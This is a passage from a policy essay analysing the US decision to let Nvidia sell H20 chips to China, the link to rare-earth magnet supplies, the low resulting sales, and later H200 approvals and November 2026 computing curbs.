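The administration hoped that selling the H20 would make China dependent on American technology, but the Chinese authorities soon told technology companies to stop ordering the chip. Some senior Chinese leaders found Lutnick's "addicted" remark "insulting", according to OODA Loop's *China tells tech giants to halt Nvidia H20 orders*, which summarizes a Financial Times report. The word recalled the nineteenth-century Opium Wars, in which Britain forced the opium trade on China and took Hong Kong.

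The remark probably hastened a policy that China already had. Rhodium Group notes that energy-efficiency rules from 2024 technically barred new H20 installations, though officials may not have enforced them. Rhodium also warned in July that talk of addiction would strengthen those in Beijing who wanted China to rely on its own technology.

Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended in April 2025, and expected the license requirement to reduce its sales by about $8 billion in the next. Nvidia (2025) reported no H20 sales to customers in China for the quarter to July 27, though it sold about $650 million of the chips to a customer elsewhere. According to AlphaStreet's transcript of the August earnings call, the company said that some Chinese customers had received licenses in the previous few weeks but that it had not yet shipped anything to them. Fortune (2025) reported that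 Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, thought H20 sales could reach $5 billion in the following quarter if "geopolitical issues" receded.

H20 sales came to about one percent of that. In its report for the quarter to October 26, Nvidia called them "insignificant" and put its total revenue under the licenses at about $50 million. Its revenue that quarter from all products sold to companies headquartered in China or Hong Kong fell to $3.0 billion from $8.1 billion a year earlier. Nvidia's annual report for the year to January 2026 puts total H20 revenue under the licenses at only about $60 million. At $12,000 a chip, that is about 5,000 chips, barely more than the number in the single cluster described in Moolenaar's letter.

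Both Washington and Beijing hindered sales. Washington issued no licenses until August, granted them only for certain customers, and wanted at least 15 percent of the revenue without publishing a rule for how Nvidia should pay it. These conditions may explain a slow start, but they don't easily explain why sales were still negligible in January. Nvidia confirmed in a 2026 filing that Beijing later restricted imports of the H200 as well.

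### What the low sales prove

The sales figures count most heavily against the "addiction" argument, which depended on Chinese developers preferring Nvidia's chips and the Chinese government letting them buy those chips. Developers do seem to have preferred Nvidia. Moolenaar's August letter cites a Financial Times report that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei chips, at the authorities' insistence, and failed because of persistent technical faults. But the government did not let developers act on that preference. Lutnick's plan assumed the better product would win in the Chinese market, while Beijing was willing to make its companies use the worse one.

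Oren Cass, who founded the think tank American Compass and signed the experts' letter, had predicted that the plan would fail. MacKenzie's *National Security Leaders Urge Commerce to Restrict H20s* quotes him calling a lasting American advantage a "futile hope", since China had always discarded foreign suppliers "as soon as China developed indigenous alternatives". The plan did fail, but earlier than he expected, because Beijing rejected the H20 before Huawei could replace it.

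The figures are a problem for other critics' arguments too. The senators had measured the H20's value by how much China wanted it, and by that test it had become less valuable by the autumn. Moolenaar's counterproposal relied on Chinese dependence almost as much as Lutnick's plan did. He had dismissed reports of Beijing's security concerns about Nvidia chips, saying Chinese developers would have no alternative "for the foreseeable future", but Beijing turned away from the H20 without waiting for one.

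The advocates' main warning remains untested, because it concerned what would happen if China received H20s in large numbers, and China received very few under the new licenses. The administration could fairly say that its approval did no harm in 2025 and that Beijing deprived its own companies of chips. But the administration had approved the sales expecting Chinese companies to buy, and the technical evidence suggests that an order of a million or more would have greatly increased China's capacity for inference. Beijing imposed much of the restriction that the advocates had wanted from Washington, and could lift it whenever Chinese companies needed the chips badly enough.

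## Whether chip controls should be bargained over, and what the bargain brought

Some objections to the July decision would stand even if the H20 were harmless. Lutnick and Bessent had said publicly that they bargained with a control the government had justified on security grounds. Whether or not the chip was really part of the deal, their statements could lead China to expect further concessions if it withheld minerals again, and lead American allies to doubt that Washington's controls would last.

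### The objection to any trade

Krishnamoorthi and Meeks opened their July 27 letter to Lutnick, published by the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP, by quoting the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The quoted passage allows the government to restrict exports that would build up another country's military to the detriment of US security, or to restrict exports when doing so would significantly further American foreign policy or fulfill international obligations. It does not list gaining an advantage in a commercial negotiation. They then argued that either the administration was letting China buy chips it considered dangerous, or it had restricted a major American company to gain leverage in tariff talks.

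The statute is a better argument against the ethane letters than against the H20 decision. It gives reasons for imposing a control, and the quoted passage doesn't stop the government from lifting one in exchange for something. Officials could also call the return of mineral supplies a foreign policy goal. The dilemma is harder to answer. Bessent's claim about Huawei's equivalent chip would resolve it if Huawei had caught up between April and July, but he didn't say that it had.

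Krishnamoorthi had already written to Kessler, the head of BIS, on July 22. In that letter, also from the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP, he agreed that the United States had to regain access to rare earths in the short term. He objected to doing so "by trading against other national security priorities", and counted both the chip-design software and the H20 as such trades. He asked Kessler whether China had fully complied with the Geneva and London agreements, how BIS tracked delays in Chinese licensing, and what would prevent interruptions once the current licenses ran out.

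His last question was about a weakness in swapping chips for minerals. China's export licenses expire, and Beijing can decline to renew them, but the United States can't take back chips that Nvidia has delivered. Washington keeps some leverage because it can still refuse future sales, but each shipment reduces it.

Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, wrote that China had tried for more than 40 years to make American security controls a negotiable part of the trade relationship, and added, "They have finally succeeded." He also expected allies to ask why they should restrict their own sales to China, such as sales of chipmaking machinery, if the United States was willing to trade away its restrictions, according to Export Compliance Daily.

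Allies matter because the United States doesn't make all the machinery that a chip factory needs. Some of it comes from ASML, which is Dutch, and Tokyo Electron, which is Japanese, and Washington had spent years persuading both governments to limit sales. Emily Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, described a war game in which the teams playing other countries "froze" their efforts to depend less on China once the American team put a deal with Beijing first. Export Compliance Daily's *Allies Viewed as Less Willing to De-Risk From China* quotes her as cautioning that how far this would happen in the real world was an open question. A war game can show that such a reaction is plausible, but not that the Dutch or Japanese government changed its policy because of the H20. Just Security's *Export Controls and U.S. Trade Policy* points out that allies had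 also suspected commercial motives behind the Biden administration's chip controls, so their distrust did not begin under Trump.

### The defense of the trade

By June 2025, magnet shortages had stopped car production, and the United States had no other supplier that could fill the gap within months. Refusing to bargain would have upheld the principle that chip controls are not negotiable, but factories would have closed in the meantime. Even Krishnamoorthi, who wanted new mines and processing plants at home and in allied countries, accepted that these would come too late to relieve the immediate shortage. A temporary deal could allow time to build them. The administration did go on to fund this work, and CSIS's *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later* counts more than $7.3 billion in capital committed by five government departments and agencies.

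The concession also looked small. The H20 control was only three months old, and both the Biden and Trump administrations had let Nvidia sell the chip in China before April 2025. The older ban on Nvidia's best chips was not up for negotiation in London, according to Transport Topics' *Export Controls Now on the Table in China Trade Talks*, a reprint of a June 2025 Bloomberg report. Some China hawks were relieved that Washington had offered to ease only its lower-priority restrictions.

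Lutnick defended bargaining with controls in general as deterrence. He told CNBC on June 11 that when China "pulled out their card of these rare earth magnets", the United States had to play a card of its own and show that it could "annoy you back equally". A government that never uses its controls this way gives up a means of pressure that its rival is already using.

Such bargaining was not new. In 2018, while negotiating a larger trade deal, Trump lifted a ban on American sales to ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, at Xi's personal request. "Too many jobs in China lost," he explained on Twitter. This contradicts CSIS's statement that export controls "were never treated as bargaining chips" in the past. The export control system survived the ZTE concession, which evidently did not permanently deter allies from cooperating, since the first Trump administration later worked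 with the Netherlands and Japan to restrict chipmaking machinery.

ZTE is an imperfect precedent, though. That ban punished one company for breaking the terms of a sanctions settlement, and Trump could replace it with another punishment. The H20 letter restricted a technology on the grounds that Chinese buyers might use it in a supercomputer, a risk that a fine can't reduce. In 2025 officials also openly described controls as part of their trade strategy, which made it easier for Beijing to ask for more.

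### Why the H20 was hard to classify

Rhodium Group separates foundational controls from transactional ones, a distinction that would let a government bargain with some controls and protect the rest. Foundational controls are meant to last. Rhodium's main example is the limits on chipmaking machinery, which hold back China's own chip production. A government imposes transactional controls to gain leverage and expects to withdraw them in exchange for sufficient concessions. Rhodium puts the 2025 restrictions on chip-design software in this group.

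The H20 control was not clearly transactional or foundational. The timing of the April letter and the officials' remarks in July suggest it was transactional. But Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi had urged the administration to restrict the H20 in January, well before the rare-earth dispute, and the requirement had no end date. So at least some of its supporters saw it as foundational in April.

A government has trouble keeping security controls separate from bargaining controls because it can't easily admit that a control is meant for bargaining. The law requires a security or foreign policy reason, so BIS gave one even for ethane, and a rival that knows Washington means to lift a restriction anyway has little reason to offer anything in return. Foreign governments have to guess which controls are negotiable, and each withdrawal makes them more likely to guess that the next one is. Just Security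 proposes that the administration state in advance which controls it will not negotiate over. That would reassure allies only if Washington kept to the list under pressure.

### Whether the deal secured rare earths

Magnet supplies recovered after the London deal. China's exports to all countries fell to 1,239 metric tons in May 2025, 73 percent below a year earlier, but had risen to 5,238 tons by March 2026, according to S&P Global (2026). Shipments to the United States recovered less fully.

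| Period | Magnets from China to the US, metric tons a month |
|---|---|
| January–July 2024, average | 602 |
| August 2025 | about 590 |
| September 2025 | 421 |
| October 2025 | 656 |
| November 2025 | 582 |
| January–July 2026, average | 503 |
| August 2026 | 512 |

The two averages come from totals in *China's Global Exports of Rare Earths* (2026) by Silverado, a Washington policy group that tracks Chinese customs data. MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026) gives the August 2026 figure and puts it 13 percent below August 2025, which implies about 590 tons in August 2025. The autumn figures come from The Asia Business Daily's *China Eases Pressure on U.S.* and Mining.com's *China's rare earth magnet exports to US decline in November*.

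By August 2025, American buyers were receiving almost as many magnets as in 2024. This is good evidence that the deal relieved the immediate crisis, but it does little to show that the H20 helped. Nvidia had still not shipped any H20s to China under the new licenses when it spoke to investors late that month. Beijing may have valued the promise of chips, but Washington had also lifted restrictions on chip software, a step both sides linked to the London talks.

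The calm ended on September 29, when BIS issued its "affiliates rule", which extended restrictions on listed Chinese companies to their subsidiaries. On October 9 China responded with a much wider set of rare-earth controls. These applied to sales between other countries and, according to *China's New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains* (Baskaran, 2025), covered products with even trace Chinese content. The United States had long claimed a similar power over foreign goods made with American technology. Trump then threatened an extra 100 percent tariff on all Chinese goods.

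Trump and Xi agreed on a one-year truce near Busan, South Korea, on October 30. China delayed its October export controls, and the United States suspended the affiliates rule in return, according to FDD's *China Pauses Some Rare Earth Export Curbs While Retaining Levers of Control* (2025). But China kept the licensing system it had introduced in April. The truce also covered port fees, farm purchases, semiconductor exports and fentanyl-related tariffs, according to Global Trade Alert, which monitors trade policy. Because it covered so many other matters, nobody can attribute later changes in rare-earth supply solely to the June deal, let alone to the H20.

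In the first seven months of 2026, US-bound magnet shipments were 16 percent below the same period of 2024. Semafor's *Chinese magnet shipments to US fall despite trade truce* (2026) compares the year to July with the 2022–2024 average and finds a 20 percent fall. Silverado found that shipments to the European Union, by contrast, rose 17 percent and those to South Korea 24 percent. If the United States made its concessions to secure reliable supplies, it still did worse than these buyers, which had not reopened sales of an advanced chip.

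Measuring imports by weight may exaggerate the American shortfall. Silverado notes that the US imported a lower weight of neodymium magnets from all countries in the first half of 2026 than two years earlier, but a higher number, because companies were importing smaller ones. But these figures don't show which factories had shortages or what they were short of.

The supply of other rare-earth products was far worse. A CSIS analysis of November 10, 2026, reported in IANS's *Chip curbs, mineral supplies test Trump's China diplomacy ahead of Xi talks* (2026), found that US imports from China of the rare-earth compounds and metals covered by the April 2025 rule averaged 19.3 metric tons a month from November 2025 to September 2026, down 75 percent from 76.8 before the rule. These figures exclude magnets, so they don't contradict the recovery in the table. Silverado (2026) found an even steeper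 fall in Chinese exports, from 792 tons between May 2024 and February 2025 to 56 tons in the same ten months a year later.

A country needs rare-earth compounds and metals to make its own magnets. China's worldwide exports of dysprosium were back to about their usual level in July 2026, but all 11 tons went to South Korea. So Americans could buy finished Chinese magnets but struggled to get an ingredient they needed to make replacements. Whether or not Beijing intended this, it preserved the dependence that had forced Washington to bargain.

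A defender of the deal could argue that the United States might have fared worse without it, and Japan's experience gives that argument some support. In January 2026 China imposed new controls on Japan, and its rare-earth shipments there fell 78 percent in two months, according to CSIS. But the Japanese case also counts against any claim that supplies were secure, because China could still restrict exports to a single country, and Japanese companies process Chinese rare earths for American industry.

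Later diplomacy did not settle the dispute over rare earths. In May 2026 a White House fact sheet listed rare earths that China had agreed to address. Henry Sanderson of the Royal United Services Institute in London told S&P Global (2026) that the wording suggested China would keep its licensing system. Fulco wrote in *US Grapples With China-Linked Critical Minerals Shortfall Left Unresolved By Trump-Xi Summit* that Trump and Xi made no headway on the mineral restrictions at their September summit. Acharya and Lawder (2026) reported in *US urges China to meet rare earths commitments ahead of Trump-Xi meetings* that in early November Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, were still urging China's vice premier, He Lifeng, to carry out the Busan terms. Krishnamoorthi had been right to ask how the administration would enforce the agreement, which restored enough magnets to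 end the emergency but did not secure the wider supply.

### Whether it invited further bargaining

Geoffrey Gertz, a former National Security Council official, warned in June 2025 that China and others "will keep on pushing this point" now that Washington had opened the door to bargaining over export controls. In July Rhodium also expected Beijing to press for more. The affiliates rule is the best test of their prediction, because officials had begun drafting it as a security measure before the London talks. China answered the rule with rare-earth controls, and within weeks the United States suspended the rule as part of a trade truce. This exchange is not in dispute, unlike the supposed swap of H20s for magnets.

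The H20 decision did not necessarily cause the exchange. At most, it gave Beijing another reason to use its mineral controls. China had already learned in the spring that the controls worked, and would probably have used them again even if the H20 had stayed restricted.

Washington also became reluctant to impose any new export controls. Before the Stockholm talks in the summer of 2025, the administration reportedly froze new controls to avoid upsetting China. CSIS wrote in 2026 that all control actions that could be seen to affect China had "effectively been paused" since Busan. This reluctance is more harmful than any single concession, because a government that fears for its mineral supply may put off controls it would otherwise impose for sound security reasons.

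The administration also began bargaining with the companies that needed licenses. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from selling the H20 and AMD's comparable chip in China. Accounts differ on whether the government approved the sales in exchange for the money. Gordon (2025), in *U.S.-China chip war*, describes it that way, but also quotes the semiconductor researcher Ray Wang, who called the payment an "add-on" to an earlier decision. Wang's account fits the dates better, because the government promised the licenses in July, before the companies agreed to pay, although it issued them only in August. The revenue share can therefore explain why the government issued the licenses when it did, but not why Trump changed his mind about the chip.

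Bessent wanted to extend the arrangement beyond chips, telling Bloomberg TV that the government now had "the model and the beta test". The arrangement's legal basis was doubtful. Just Security points out that the Constitution bans taxes on exports and that the 2018 act bars fees for considering license applications. The revenue also turned out to be small, since 15 percent of the roughly $60 million in H20 sales that Nvidia had reported by January 2026 would be $9 million.

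Moolenaar objected that the payments gave the government an incentive to approve sales that would improve China's AI. This concern became more serious in late 2025, when the administration agreed to allow sales of the much stronger H200 to China in exchange for 25 percent of the sales. In July, Sacks had defended the H20 sales partly by saying that Washington still would not sell China its state-of-the-art chips. The H200 was no longer Nvidia's best chip, but it was far closer to the best than the H20 was, so allowing its sale was a much bigger concession than the one made in July.

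Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, disclosed in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the approvals came within six months. The buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. Approval did not mean that the chips shipped, since China restricted imports of the H200 and little had come of the earlier H20 licenses.

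The H200 approvals are weaker evidence for Gertz's prediction that China would push for concessions than the numbers suggest. Nvidia pushed for the sales, while Beijing held back its own companies from buying the chip. Huang denied under oath that senior Chinese officials had asked him to lobby for it. Krishnamoorthi's complaint about the August deal fits these events more closely. He said that by "putting a price on our security concerns", Washington was telling China and US allies that American security principles were negotiable "for the right fee".

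### The November 2026 curbs

The administration could still tighten controls. On November 16, 2026, three days before Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen, it announced restrictions to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American computing power remotely through data centers in other countries. Limits on chip exports alone don't prevent this, because a company that rents chips abroad doesn't need to import them.

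The curbs are evidence against the critics' strongest warning, that Washington had bargained away its ability to act. But officials had disagreed about how far to go. IANS, citing the New York Times, reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Greer and much of the National Security Council staff favored broader limits on China's access to AI chips, while Lutnick wanted a softer approach. Supporters of a tough line feared that Trump would reverse the new restrictions or use them to bargain with Xi. H. R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, said Trump was often held back by "his belief that he can get the deal nobody else can get".

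Their fears aren't evidence that Trump planned such a trade, but the timing gave them some basis. The curbs close a gap in the existing chip controls, as a foundational measure would, but they also came just before a summit, when new leverage is most useful. China had kept some leverage too, because a week earlier it had extended the pause on its October 2025 rare-earth controls by only two months (Fitzgerald, 2026, *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*). When the pause runs out in January 2027, Beijing can ask for relief from the new chip restrictions in exchange for another extension.
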